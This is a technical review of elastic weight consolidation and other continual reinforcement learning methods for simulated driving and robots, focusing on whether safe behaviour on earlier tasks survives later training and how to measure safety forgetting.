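Performance dipped whenever PPO-EWC began a new street. Gaurav attributes the dip to the penalty, which pulls the policy back while it is trying new actions. But on the second street, the penalty is still zero when training begins. On the third and fourth, the penalty terms for older streets can pull the policy back from the start. PPO-EWC also starts each street with a new critic, whose poor estimates could cause a dip on any street. Plain PPO starts each street with a new critic too, so comparing the size of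 the two algorithms' dips on the same seeds would show how much of the dip comes from the penalty.

The halting rule makes the score of 1.4 harder to interpret. An agent can score one either by learning the first street and then failing on the second, which shows a lack of plasticity, or by learning all four and forgetting all but the last. EWC is a remedy only for forgetting. A table of each street's result after each stage would distinguish the two cases.

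Even so, the difference between plain PPO and PPO-EWC is probably real. Plain PPO's average of 1.4 out of 4 is low, and Gaurav calls it much lower than PPO-EWC's. The experiment supports the claim that EWC can help a PPO policy drive several simulated streets after sequential training, but it provides much less evidence about safety.

### What "solved" leaves out

The thesis does not define the score at which a street counts as solved. It gives the reward range as −100 to 100 and rescales rewards to between 0 and 1, but the listed rewards can add up to more than 100. For example, a car that reaches the goal in 60 steps collects 250 − 60 = 190. Without discounting, a car that crashes after 20 steps also gets about −120, which is oddly better than the −150 for a car that wanders until the time limit.

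A larger problem is that collisions, road departures and stops all carry the same penalty. Suppose one policy hits the parked car in 10 of 100 episodes on the first street, and another stops behind it in 10 of 100, at the same point on the road. The two policies get the same score, although only the first is dangerous. The thesis doesn't report how often each event happened on old streets, for plain PPO or PPO-EWC. Counting them would have taken little extra work, because the simulator already computes a proposition for each event.

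The number of different evaluation drives is also important. A policy that always chooses its most probable command will repeat the same drive if it starts from the same position and the parked cars don't move. A hundred successes would then contain no more information than one, and would not show what happens if the car starts half a metre further left. If the starting positions vary, the number tested matters, but the thesis does not report it.

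### Does delta do more than weaken lambda?

With small training steps, setting $\delta = 8$ is roughly like dividing $\lambda$ by eight, so the average pull towards the old weights depends mainly on $\lambda/\delta$. At $\lambda = 8$, the average pull is 1 with $\delta = 8$ and 8 with $\delta = 1$. If the best average pull is about 1, then $\delta = 8$ should do better than $\delta = 1$ above that point, as Gaurav found, even if the timing of the penalty makes no difference.

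To isolate the effect of timing, a developer could hold $\lambda/\delta$ constant, for example by running $\lambda = 8$ with $\delta = 8$ against $\lambda = 1$ with $\delta = 1$ on the same seeds, and compare both learning on the new street and collisions on the old ones. If the two perform equally well, $\delta$ is only another way to set $\lambda$. The two settings match only approximately under optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each step, so it would be sensible to test a few neighbouring values of $\lambda$ too.

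Gaurav's existing runs could provide a first test. If timing is irrelevant, the four curves should overlap when the number of streets solved is plotted against $\lambda/\delta$ instead of $\lambda$ alone, and the best $\lambda$ should rise with $\delta$, from about 1 at $\delta = 1$ to about 8 at $\delta = 8$. The thesis reports a single optimum near 1, which counts slightly against the simple explanation, but the results below the optimum were too irregular to locate a peak precisely.

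### Could the car tell the streets apart?

None of the 13 inputs gives the position of a parked car. The six propositions also change meaning from street to street:

| Input | Street 1 | Street 2 | Street 3 | Street 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stopped | stopped | stopped | stopped |
| 2 | out of bounds | out of bounds | out of bounds | out of bounds |
| 3 | near goal | unused | past car A | past car A |
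| 4 | collided | unused | past car B | past car B |
| 5 | unused | past car | collided with A | collided with A |
| 6 | unused | collided | collided with B | collided with B |

The inputs' changing meanings probably do little harm. If a collision ends the episode, *collided* becomes true only when the car has no more decisions to make. The same applies to *near goal* on the first street and *past car* on the second, since both mark the end of the drive. The only changing inputs that can affect a later decision are *past car A* on streets 3 and 4 and *past car B* on street 4. Those inputs are zero whenever the car makes a decision on the first two streets, so EWC assigns no importance to the first-layer weights attached to them. Later training can change those weights without affecting what the network does on the first two streets.

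The missing positions matter more. Until the car is 10 metres past the first parked car, all six propositions are normally false on every street. Cars on streets 1 and 2 with the same position, speed and heading therefore have identical inputs, and the policy must give them the same action probabilities, although the parked car is in the opposite lane on one street and directly ahead on the other. The table also has no proposition for the third parked car on street 4, so nothing in the inputs indicates that it is there.

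Even without any forgetting, these look-alike states might explain some of the results. On street 2 the car learns to swerve, and it will then swerve at the same place on street 1. Joint training would also give the car conflicting feedback for the same inputs, which could be why it learned slowly.

The conflict cannot be total, because some seeds solved all four streets. If the parked cars always stand in the same places, a policy can memorise where to steer using only its own position. A single path might even work on all four streets, moving into the opposite lane before the first car and returning before the spot where the opposite-lane car stands. A network that has found such a path has not necessarily retained four separate skills, and it may never have learned to react to a parked car.

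Two checks would settle much of this. The first is to record the path that a successful policy drives on each street and see whether the paths are the same. The second is to add the parked cars' positions to the inputs, vary them between episodes and repeat the experiment. If plain PPO still solves only 1.4 streets while joint training now solves all four, forgetting is the better explanation for the low score. (All of this assumes that the software supplies exactly the inputs listed in the thesis.)

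### A closer test: four kinds of parking

Two later studies repeated the basic design with parking spaces. Nolle, Cusack and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained a simulated car with PPO on perpendicular spaces, then on diagonal spaces at 25° and 50°, and finally on parallel spaces. Each stage lasted 500,000 steps, and the results are averages over five runs. Success on each type of space fell as soon as training moved to the next. EWC reduced the drop but did not prevent it.

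Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put numbers on this with a measure called backward transfer:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\big).$$

$T$ is the number of tasks, $R_{i,i}$ is the success rate on task $i$ just after training on it, and $R_{T,i}$ is the success rate on that task at the end of the sequence. A value of −0.9 means that the success rate on the earlier tasks fell by an average of 90 percentage points.

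| Lambda | Decay factor for old importance | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| no EWC | – | −0.904 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.818 |
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.813 |
| 10 | 0.9 | −0.820 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.764 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.773 |

This result for EWC is much worse than Gaurav's. Even the best setting left a loss of 76 points, and the improvement of 14 points may overstate what EWC preserved, because backward transfer also improves when a policy learns less in the first place. If success reaches 0.86 instead of 1.00 and still ends at 0.10, the score improves by 0.14 although the policy has retained nothing extra. Unexpectedly, a smaller decay factor went with slightly less forgetting, even though it discards old importance values faster. The published table has no measure of spread, so this could be chance.

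The search over lambda was also narrow. Backward transfer barely changed between 0.5 and 10, but the effect of a much stronger penalty remains unknown. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used 400 for their Atari agent, although the scale of lambda differs between systems. However, Nolle and colleagues found that a lambda of 10 reduced the benefit of earlier training for later tasks.

Joint training worked better here than it did on Gaurav's streets. When the researchers mixed the four tasks at random throughout training, the car reached success rates similar to those from training on each task alone. One network could therefore represent all four behaviours from the inputs it had, so the collapse under sequential training was mostly due to forgetting. Parallel parking was difficult even when trained alone, because the reward penalised the car for facing one way in the space, although either direction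 was acceptable. The car mastered the task with PPO once the researchers changed the reward and retuned the training settings.

The order of tasks also mattered. In the 2025 study, the car learned none of the four tasks when training started with parallel parking. Nolle and colleagues examined the Fisher values in the network's first layer and found that, under sequential training, every task relied on much the same weights as perpendicular parking. Training on each task alone produced more distinct patterns. The first task in a driving curriculum may therefore shape the network for all the others, and a stability bias that holds those first weights in place would strengthen that effect.

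Neither study measured safety on earlier tasks. Each parking episode ends in success, a crash or a timeout, but the published results give only success rates. A drop in the success rate from 100% to 10% could mean that the car now crashes into neighbouring cars in 90% of attempts, or that it stops beside the space and runs out of time.

### PPO on a standard robot benchmark

Continual World is a set of simulated robot-arm tasks for comparing continual-learning methods. Most earlier work on it used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that stores past experience in a replay buffer and trains on it repeatedly. Dziarmaga, Arczewski and colleagues tested PPO on five of the tasks, including closing a tap and pushing an object, in *On-Policy Algorithms for Continual Reinforcement Learning (Student Abstract)* (2025). They trained for a million steps per task and averaged the results over 20 seeds.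 In the table, success is the average over all five tasks at the end of training, and forgetting is the average drop in success since each task's own training ended.

| Method | PPO success | PPO forgetting | SAC success | SAC forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.164 | 0.271 | 0.212 | 0.764 |
| Equal penalty on every weight | 0.348 | −0.016 | 0.639 | 0.072 |
| EWC | 0.375 | 0.015 | 0.817 | 0.051 |
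| PackNet | 0.387 | 0.073 | 0.842 | −0.011 |

PackNet reserves part of the network for each task and freezes that part after training on the task. All three methods left PPO with little forgetting, and EWC left almost none. But the robot still succeeded in only 37.5% of attempts, because it had not learned the tasks well. Adding success and forgetting gives the approximate success rate just after training on each task, which was 0.39 for PPO with EWC and 0.87 for SAC with EWC.

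The table also gives evidence on whether the individual Fisher values help. With SAC, EWC scored 0.817, well above the 0.639 from penalizing every weight equally. With PPO, the scores were much closer, at 0.375 and 0.348. Dziarmaga and colleagues suspect that PPO does poorly in general because it lacks a replay buffer, and they plan methods designed for algorithms of its type. They did not measure any safety cost, so the study shows how well EWC preserves robot skills under PPO but not whether it keeps a robot from breaking rules.

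### What a replay buffer changes

In the parking experiments, SAC could still park in perpendicular spaces long after training had moved on from them, but it began to lose this ability at about 1.25 million steps. Its buffer of stored experience held a million steps, so the old parking data stayed in training until new data replaced them. Nolle and colleagues conclude that the buffer delayed forgetting but did not prevent it.

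PPO cannot use such a buffer directly, because its update is designed for data from a recent version of the policy. A developer using PPO can instead collect new data on the old streets. Several driving methods work roughly this way, although their main purpose is usually faster learning.

Niu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Driving Policy Optimization with Closed-Loop Individualized Curricula*, built a curriculum from a library of 65,494 dangerous motorway scenarios, in which up to four other vehicles try to cause an accident. The method, called CLIC, repeats a loop ten times:

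1. Test the current policy on 4,096 scenarios drawn at random, and record which ones end in an accident.
2. Train a second network to predict, from a scenario's description, whether the car will have an accident in it.
3. Draw 128 scenarios for training, with a higher chance for those where the predicted risk is higher.
4. Train the driving policy on them with SAC.

This study did measure a form of old-task safety. After training, Niu and colleagues retested the car on every scenario it had passed beforehand. With CLIC it still passed 90.3% of them, compared with 87.4% when training scenarios were drawn at random. The spread across five seeds was 1.6 and 2.9 points, respectively, so the results suggest an advantage for CLIC but do not establish it.

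In the other 9.7%, training introduced an accident. The untrained car passed 62% of the library, so the new accidents amount to about 6% of all scenarios, or roughly 3,900. Training removed many more accidents than it added, and total success rose to 79.8%. That average alone would not show the new accidents, just as average accuracy does not show negative flips in image classification.

One weakness of this comparison is that "before" means a network with random weights, which mostly drove straight on and happened to avoid trouble. Failing one of those scenarios after training is a safety regression, but not the loss of a learned skill. Niu and colleagues came closer to testing for forgetting in another experiment, where they saved the policy and the accident predictor after each of the ten rounds, then tested every policy on the scenarios that each predictor selected. Later policies generally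 did better, including on scenarios chosen in earlier rounds. But those scenarios remained in the library and could return to training at any time, whereas Gaurav's experiment gave no assurance of such a return.

One curriculum compared in the study resembles Gaurav's. It began with scenarios that had one other vehicle, then added those with two, three and four while keeping the earlier ones in the training set. Its success rate was 76.2%, compared with 75.4% for random selection, so ordering scenarios from few vehicles to many helped little by itself.

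### Curricula at a larger scale

By August 2026, researchers were running driving curricula on far more data. Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, trained PPO policies for two billion steps in GPUDrive, a fast simulator that replays recorded traffic. One policy controlled all the vehicles in a scene. Their method, CL4AD, scores each scenario by how useful it should be for learning, for example because the policy succeeds in it only half the time. It then chooses which of the scenarios it has already seen to repeat:

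$$P(i) = (1-\rho)\,P_{\text{useful}}(i) + \rho\,P_{\text{stale}}(i).$$

The first term gives more weight to scenarios with high scores, and the second to scenarios that training has not used for a long time. The value of $\rho$ was 0.1 or 0.3. The second term is meant to keep the scores up to date, but it also brings those unused scenarios back into training.

With 1,000 training scenarios, the curriculum reached 99% success on unseen scenarios a billion steps earlier than uniform sampling and cut training time by 77%. Episodes do not end after a collision, so a car that hits something can still reach its goal and count as successful. Koprulu and colleagues therefore tracked collisions and road departures separately, and both rates came close to zero by the later stages of training. But the goals in the test scenarios were only about one second of driving ahead, which left little time for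 anything to go wrong.

A separate measure scored how closely the cars' off-road behaviour matched recorded human driving, with higher scores meaning a closer match. Uniform sampling scored 0.901 and the curricula scored between 0.685 and 0.804, so their faster progress towards the goal did not make the driving more like human driving.

Koprulu and colleagues did not measure old-task safety, because their collision rates cover all test scenarios together and no group of scenarios permanently leaves training. In a side experiment that is still relevant, they let the curriculum repeat only the 100 highest-ranked scenarios out of 1,000, and collisions and road departures stayed higher for the first 600 policy updates. They attribute this to less practice on the wider set, where the remaining failures were. The experiment doesn't show whether the policy forgot safe behaviour or had not yet learned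 it, but in both cases a success score recovered before the safety measures did.

### Generated experience and stored skills

A developer who can't keep old driving data could train a model to generate similar data. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Generative Replay for Autonomous Driving* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. The model generates experience in the driving network's compressed internal representation, not as camera images. Training mixes generated and new experience in a proportion that changes over time. The abstract reports better learning efficiency and generalisation than earlier methods, but not the violation rate on earlier tasks, which is the important measure for safety. Near-collisions are rare in ordinary driving, so a generator that reproduces typical traffic well could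 still leave them out.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Skill-abstracting continual reinforcement learning for safe, efficient, and comfortable autonomous driving*, stored behaviour in separate networks instead. Their task was car following, in which the agent controls only its speed behind another vehicle, on both smooth and rough roads. Several "worker" networks learn distinct driving skills from existing driving models, and a "chief" network learns to combine them. Because the skills have their own networks, updating the chief does not overwrite them, but the chief drives the car and keeps changing.

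Chen and colleagues report a "degradation rate" that compares the chief with separate expert models rather than with its own earlier performance, so it does not directly measure forgetting. The rate covers only efficiency on smooth roads and comfort on rough ones. They left out safety because a safeguard already prevented rear-end collisions. On smooth roads, the chief's degradation was 0.17, worse than the 0.07 of an ordinary agent without stored skills. On rough roads, the chief did much better, at 1.32 against the ordinary agent's 4.69.

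The study's main safety result is a 34% reduction in a measure of dangerous closeness, which combines how long and by how much the time to a collision falls below four seconds. The chief kept an average gap of 7.0 seconds to the vehicle in front, compared with 2.2 seconds for the ordinary agent. A car that far back will rarely come close to a collision, so the improvement may owe more to the chief's caution than to its stored skills. The reduction was measured with leading vehicles that were not in the training data, so it tests generalisation. Chen and colleagues give no corresponding figure for vehicles the policy had learned to follow earlier.

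## Why violations return after later training

None of the driving studies that used EWC counted violations on earlier tasks. To explain why violations return, we have to rely on the mathematics of the penalty and on experiments with simulated robots and Atari games. There are six plausible causes, which can act together:

| Cause | Support |
|---|---|
| The penalty is soft, so a strong push from the new task outweighs it | follows from the formula; not isolated in an experiment |
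| Fisher values are small where the policy is confident | follows from the formula; measured outside reinforcement learning |
| Rare dangerous states barely affect the average | reasoned for EWC; an Atari experiment shows related forgetting |
| EWC preserves unsafe behaviour that earned reward | results from simulated robots |
| New conditions lead the agent into unfamiliar states | violations rise when simulated robots change task |
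| Small errors add up over an episode | arithmetic |

### A soft penalty can be outweighed

EWC penalizes changes to a weight but does not forbid them, so the weight still moves if the gain on the new street is large enough. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) point out in *SafeAdapt* that a strong enough reward signal can therefore degrade safety by any amount. Their own EWC agents lost some safe behaviour in Frozen Lake, a small grid world.

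Raising lambda doesn't remove the problem. If lambda doubles, the same push moves a weight half as far, but a push twice as strong still moves it the original distance. A developer who tunes lambda on two streets can't know how strongly training on a third will push the weights.

But a weak penalty is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control*, Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025) trained a simulated running robot first with both legs and then without its back leg, with lambda values of 0.5, 1, 5, 10, 25 and 100. Every value reduced forgetting compared with no penalty, but higher values did not necessarily reduce it more. If the penalty had simply been too weak, retention should have risen with lambda, at least until the training steps became unstable.

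### Confident decisions get little protection

For a policy with two actions, the Fisher value is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one action, so it is close to zero when the policy is almost certain. In a hypothetical example, one weight sets the score $z$ that determines how likely the car is to brake near a parked vehicle, which is the safe action. The policy uses the same weight on the new street, where PPO pushes it down with a constant gradient of magnitude 0.5. The penalty multiplies the squared terms by $\lambda/2$, with $\lambda = 10$.

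The weight stops $0.5/(10F)$ away from its old value, where the two forces balance. Braking stops being the more probable action when $z$ falls to zero, so the safety margin is the old value of $z$, which is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

| Old chance of braking | Fisher value | Margin | Distance moved | New chance of braking | Push needed to reverse the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
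| 0.80 | 0.16 | 1.39 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 2.2 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 2.20 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 2.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 4.60 | 5.05 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

The policy that braked 60% of the time is still more likely to brake than to drive on, but the one that braked 99% of the time is now more likely to drive on. The second policy's margin was about eleven times as large, but its weight moved 24 times as far. EWC gives the most protection to a moderately confident choice, with a probability of about 0.82. At 0.999, a push of only 0.07 would reverse the decision.

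The quadratic approximation causes this failure. If the penalty used the true divergence between the old and new probabilities, with the same lambda, the probability would fall only from 0.99 to 0.94. But calculating the true divergence during later training requires states from the old street, and EWC is meant to work without them.

The problem would be less clear-cut in a real network than in this example. A weight usually affects many decisions, and those the network is less certain about would raise the weight's Fisher value. The push from a new street also tends to weaken as the car learns. The outcome also depends on the constants. With Gaurav's version of the penalty, which is twice as strong, the weight would move 2.53 and the car would still brake 89% of the time.

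Liu and Chang found the same weakness in image classifiers, and *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports measurements of it in a model of battery wear. When the researchers computed Fisher values after training had converged, the EWC penalty was about one ten-thousandth of the ordinary training loss and had no effect. They instead computed the values at the tenth epoch, while the gradients were still substantial. Their formula has no coefficient (lambda) to scale the penalty, so adding a large one might also have helped.

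However, a single coefficient cannot correct for uneven confidence. In the braking example, lambda would have to be about 240 to hold the 0.99 decision as stiffly as a lambda of 10 holds the 0.60 decision. That would also hold every uncertain decision 24 times more stiffly, so the car would be much less able to learn the new street.

### Rare dangers barely count

EWC averages each weight's Fisher value over a sample of states from the old street. Suppose a weight matters only when the car is within a metre of a parked vehicle. Its Fisher value is 0.24 in those states, but they make up one in a thousand of the sample, so the average is 0.00024. A push of about 0.001 is then enough to reverse a decision that would have needed a push of at least 0.97 if EWC had used the value of 0.24.

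The sample might also miss these states entirely. Coursey and colleagues sampled 20 episodes in their 2025 paper and one in their 2026 paper. If 5% of episodes include a close approach, the chance that the sample contains none is 36% with 20 episodes and 95% with one. Gaurav's sample leaves out failed drives, so it includes a state just before a crash only if another drive passed through that state and recovered.

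Good driving makes the shortage worse, because a car that keeps its distance produces few close approaches. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes this cycle in DQN agents. As the policy improves, the states it avoids shrink to a tiny share of the training data. The network then no longer assigns them low values, and the policy can drift back to them. A large penalty for crashing doesn't help once the crashes have left the replay buffer. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians from time to time to retain what it learned about avoiding them.

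In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) found a similar cycle in a policy-gradient agent playing the Atari game Pong. They declared the bottom of the screen off limits to the agent's paddle and set a penalty larger than any return the agent could earn. A separate program blocked each forbidden move, so they could count attempts without letting any succeed. The table gives attempts per episode, with standard errors, after the agent had mastered the game.

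| How the agent chose actions | While learning continued | With learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, using the policy's probabilities | 0.012 ± 0.004 | 0.003 ± 0.001 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0 |

The agent's attempts at forbidden moves became rarer only when learning stopped, which strongly suggests that further training was erasing the safe behaviour. While learning continued, the probability of a forbidden move varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The agent never changed games and did not use EWC, so the experiment shows that ordinary training can undo a nearly certain safe choice, but not whether EWC would have preserved it.

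### EWC preserves whatever earned reward

A Fisher value measures how strongly a weight affects the policy's choices, regardless of whether those choices are safe. If a car has learned to pass close to parked vehicles because it saves time, EWC protects the weights that produce this behaviour just as it protects those that produce careful steering. Better retention can therefore lead to more violations, because it can preserve unsafe behaviour, such as speeding, that the car would have lost by forgetting how to drive fast.

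Gaurav's reward penalises stopping and colliding equally, so the policy has little reason to prefer stopping, and EWC has no such preference to preserve. The reward therefore needs revising before EWC is applied.

In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), Josifovski, Gu and colleagues accounted for safety from the start by training a robot arm in simulation with a separate cost for reaching its joints' rotation limits. The simulation varied joint stiffness and damping widely, and the Fisher values came from runs in those varied conditions. The arm then adapted to one target at a time, with lambda set to 1 and a safety limit one-tenth as large as before.

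EWC therefore protected a policy that had already learned to respect the limits. Josifovski and colleagues report that the arm adapted while minimising safety risks and retaining its general policy. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on self-improving robots, describes the result more narrowly, as control of average costs under the tested conditions.

### Unfamiliar states and small errors

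The Fisher values describe only the states in the sample. If later training makes the car start its swerve half a metre earlier on the first street, the positions that follow may all be new to it, so EWC won't have measured which weights matter there. A change in the car or its surroundings has a similar effect even if the policy is unchanged. For example, worn brakes bring the car closer to parked vehicles than it has ever been.

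Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, gives a bound for a policy that has adapted to one set of conditions. If the conditions change by an amount $\delta$, then

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{violation}) \le \alpha + L\,\delta,$$

where $\alpha$ is the violation probability before the change and $L$ is the sensitivity of safety to the conditions. The bound assumes that the environment's behaviour and the safety cost vary smoothly with the conditions. It sets a ceiling on the risk after a change, so it does not show that violations will actually rise.

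Tomashevskiy also tested a DQN agent on a simulated motorway, where it had to make room for vehicles joining from a ramp while the traffic's density, speed and aggressiveness changed. Over ten seeds, an agent without any added safety mechanism had violations in 6.9% of the first 1,000 steps after a change, and in 7.0% of steps between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after it. There was no sign of an initial spike, but the test cannot isolate the effect of a single change on a driving policy. The traffic had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so each 1,000-step window contained about 500 changes. Even at the slowest rate tested, 1% per step, a window would contain about ten.

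Small error rates also add up over a drive. Suppose the car has a 1% chance of an error at each of 50 independent decisions. The chance of a drive with no errors is $0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$, so about 39% of drives contain at least one. To keep that share to 1%, the error rate per decision would have to be about 0.02%.

A method that preserves 99% of safe decisions could still leave a car that makes an unsafe choice on more than a third of its drives, assuming 50 decisions per drive and independent errors. Not every unsafe choice causes a collision, and real errors are not independent. The share of drives with an unsafe choice could be as low as 1% if the errors all fell in the same drives, or as high as 50% if no drive had more than one. Some clustering is likely, because one mistake can put the car in an unfamiliar position where another is more likely.

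### The damaged-robot and robot-arm benchmarks

Two studies by Coursey and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on safety under EWC. The 2025 study used two simulated legged robots. The 2026 study used the same two robots and added a robot arm:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Safety constraint | Training steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | intact, back leg missing, front leg missing | speed at most 3.21 m/s | 1 million |
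| Ant, a four-legged robot | intact, both back legs missing, both front legs missing | speed at most 2.62 m/s | 1 million |
| Safe Continual World, a robot arm | close a tap, push a button, close a drawer | do not tip a coffee mug | 2 million |

Each legged robot goes through eight stages: intact, back missing, intact, front missing, back missing, intact, front missing, intact. The arm does its three tasks in order, then repeats them. For the legged robots, the cost is 1 for every step above the speed limit. For the arm, it is the mug's tilt in degrees, up to 90 when the mug lies flat. These rules stay the same throughout. The legged robots earn reward for moving forward quickly, which conflicts with the speed limit.

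The 2026 study compared plain PPO with three algorithms that enforce a cost limit: constrained policy optimization (CPO), PPO-Lagrangian and CPPO-PID. CPPO-PID adjusts the Lagrange multiplier using the current excess cost, the accumulated excess and any recent rise in cost. The study also tested PPO-EWC, with lambda between 11 and 23, and a replay method that filled half of each PPO update with stored experience.

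The table gives means over five seeds and all tasks, with the spread for cost. Forgetting is the drop in reward between leaving a task and returning to it, divided by the improvement during training. For the arm, success replaces reward in this calculation.

| Benchmark | Algorithm | Final reward or success | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 ± 2,759 |
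| | CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 ± 110 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 ± 453 |
| | CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 ± 281 |
| | PPO-EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 ± 3,476 |
| | Replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 ± 1,182 |
| Ant | PPO | 3,282 | 0.022 | 9,181 ± 3,031 |
| | CPO | 2,709 | 0.303 | 886 ± 86 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 2,676 | 0.001 | 1,010 ± 369 |
| | CPPO-PID | 2,689 | 0.013 | 801 ± 83 |
| | PPO-EWC | 3,645 | 0.008 | 11,062 ± 2,273 |
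| Robot arm | PPO | 0.89 | 0.440 | 112,210 ± 245,724 |
| | CPO | 0.85 | 0.560 | 68,818 ± 92,071 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.12 | 0.025 | 55,758 ± 97,359 |
| | CPPO-PID | 0.01 | −0.618 | 18,057 ± 20,716 |
| | PPO-EWC | 0.88 | 0.366 | 130,253 ± 207,225 |

On the legged robots, the three constrained algorithms had costs between about a fifteenth and a ninth of PPO's, while PPO-EWC's costs stayed close to PPO's. CPO had the highest forgetting score on every benchmark. On the arm, PPO-Lagrangian and CPPO-PID had lower costs but rarely completed the tasks, so their forgetting scores mean little. Replay had a low cost on HalfCheetah mainly because the robot barely learned to run. On the other two benchmarks, Replay ran out of memory and could not train reliably.

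The cost totals are more useful for comparing algorithms than for counting violations. On the intact HalfCheetah, plain PPO finished with a return of about 3,890. Over a standard 1,000-step episode, that implies an average speed of at least 3.9 metres per second, well above the limit. Yet its total cost was about 20,000, which would mean violations in only 2% of a million steps. The published totals are probably sums of logged averages rather than of costs at individual steps.

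The Ant results are the most worrying for anyone who hopes that EWC will preserve safety. PPO-EWC forgot less than PPO and earned more reward, but its total cost was 20% higher. The breakdown by task suggests a reason:

| Ant task | PPO reward | PPO-EWC reward | PPO cost | PPO-EWC cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4,076 | 4,852 | 14,360 | 17,906 |
| Front legs missing | 2,896 | 3,193 | 7,807 | 9,976 |
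| Back legs missing | 2,873 | 2,892 | 5,376 | 5,304 |

PPO-EWC had higher costs on the two tasks where it earned clearly more reward, and about equal costs where the rewards were about equal. Reward and cost also moved together on the intact HalfCheetah, where both were lower under EWC. We would expect this pattern if EWC preserves fast running whether or not it breaks the speed limit.

The result doesn't show that EWC made the Ant less safe, because the spreads of the two total costs overlap and there were only five seeds. Coursey and colleagues also tuned each algorithm separately, and their published settings give PPO-EWC a larger network than PPO on this robot (64 neurons against 32). The larger network might have learned to run faster even without EWC.

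The 2025 study found an even larger gap between PPO-EWC and CPO. On the intact HalfCheetah, PPO-EWC had a total cost of 25,044 and CPO had 787. Coursey and colleagues write that the PPO-EWC agent "completely ignored the velocity constraint". PPO-EWC kept more of its reward on this task, losing 26% between visits while CPO lost 47%. But the study did not include plain PPO, so it could not show whether EWC changed the agent's safety. The two papers are also not fully independent, because CPO's results on the Ant are the same in both.

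The Ant is also a weak test of forgetting, because most of the agents were still improving late in the sequence. In the 2025 study, PPO-EWC's forgetting score on the intact Ant was −402%, meaning that its reward was about five times as high when it returned to that task as when it left. Practice with missing legs had improved its movement in general.

### Violations at the start of a task

Training curves from Coursey and colleagues show that costs rose at the start of a task for all methods, even though the safety constraint had not changed. The clearest example is CPO on the robot arm. Its cost spiked when the arm first moved from the tap to the button, and spiked again when the arm returned to the button after training on the drawer and the tap again.

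Unfamiliar states explain the first spike better than forgetting does. The arm had never learned to push the button safely, and although the mug and the rule were the same as before, the new goal required different movements around the mug. The second spike is better evidence of forgetting, since the arm had already trained on that task. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets the constraint when the reward changes. The second spike shows that enforcing a cost limit on the current task does not preserve safety on an earlier one, but it doesn't show how EWC fails, because CPO doesn't use EWC.

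The total cost over all of training can hide such a spike. CPO's average total cost was 8,388 on the button task, far below its 106,108 on the tap task. For a car, the first drives after returning to a street may matter more than the total, because a developer who assumes the car has retained what it learned there might let it drive there without further training. Safe EWC, a variant of PPO-EWC that subtracts the cost from the reward, avoided the spikes but rarely completed the arm's tasks.

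### Measuring forgotten safety

The forgetting scores above measure reward or success, not cost, so equal scores don't guarantee equal safety. On the button task, PPO and PPO-EWC both succeeded every time by the end, and both had a forgetting score of 0.01. PPO's total cost was 4,296 and PPO-EWC's was 39,557. Both totals varied enormously between seeds, so they don't show that PPO was safer.

A cost-based measure would compare the same policy function at two moments:

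$$\text{cost forgetting on task } \kappa \;=\; J_C^{(\kappa)}(\theta_{\text{return}}) \;-\; J_C^{(\kappa)}(\theta^*_\kappa).$$

$\theta^*_\kappa$ is the weights when training on task $\kappa$ last ended, and $\theta_{\text{return}}$ is the weights when the agent next returns to the task, before any new update. $J_C^{(\kappa)}$ is the expected cost per episode on that task. A developer would estimate both terms with learning switched off and from the same set of starting positions. A positive result means safety has deteriorated.

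In the invented example at the start of this report, the average return on the first street rose from 60 to 63, while collisions per episode rose from 0 to 0.10. Reward-based forgetting is −3, which looks like an improvement, but cost forgetting is 0.10. The developer should also report the cost itself, because a robot that always breaks the speed limit has a cost forgetting of zero, since its cost never rises.

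Anisimov and colleagues offer two further measures. The critical-state safety rate is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}_{\text{sc}}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{sc}}} \phi(s),$$

where $\mathcal{S}_{\text{sc}}$ is the set of safety-critical states, those with at least one unsafe action, and $\phi(s)$ is 1 if the policy's most probable action in state $s$ is safe and 0 otherwise. Every critical state counts equally, however rarely the agent visits it, so a rare danger cannot disappear into the average. In a grid world, a program can list all these states. A driving simulator has too many, so the developer would have to choose a sample of positions and speeds near parked vehicles.

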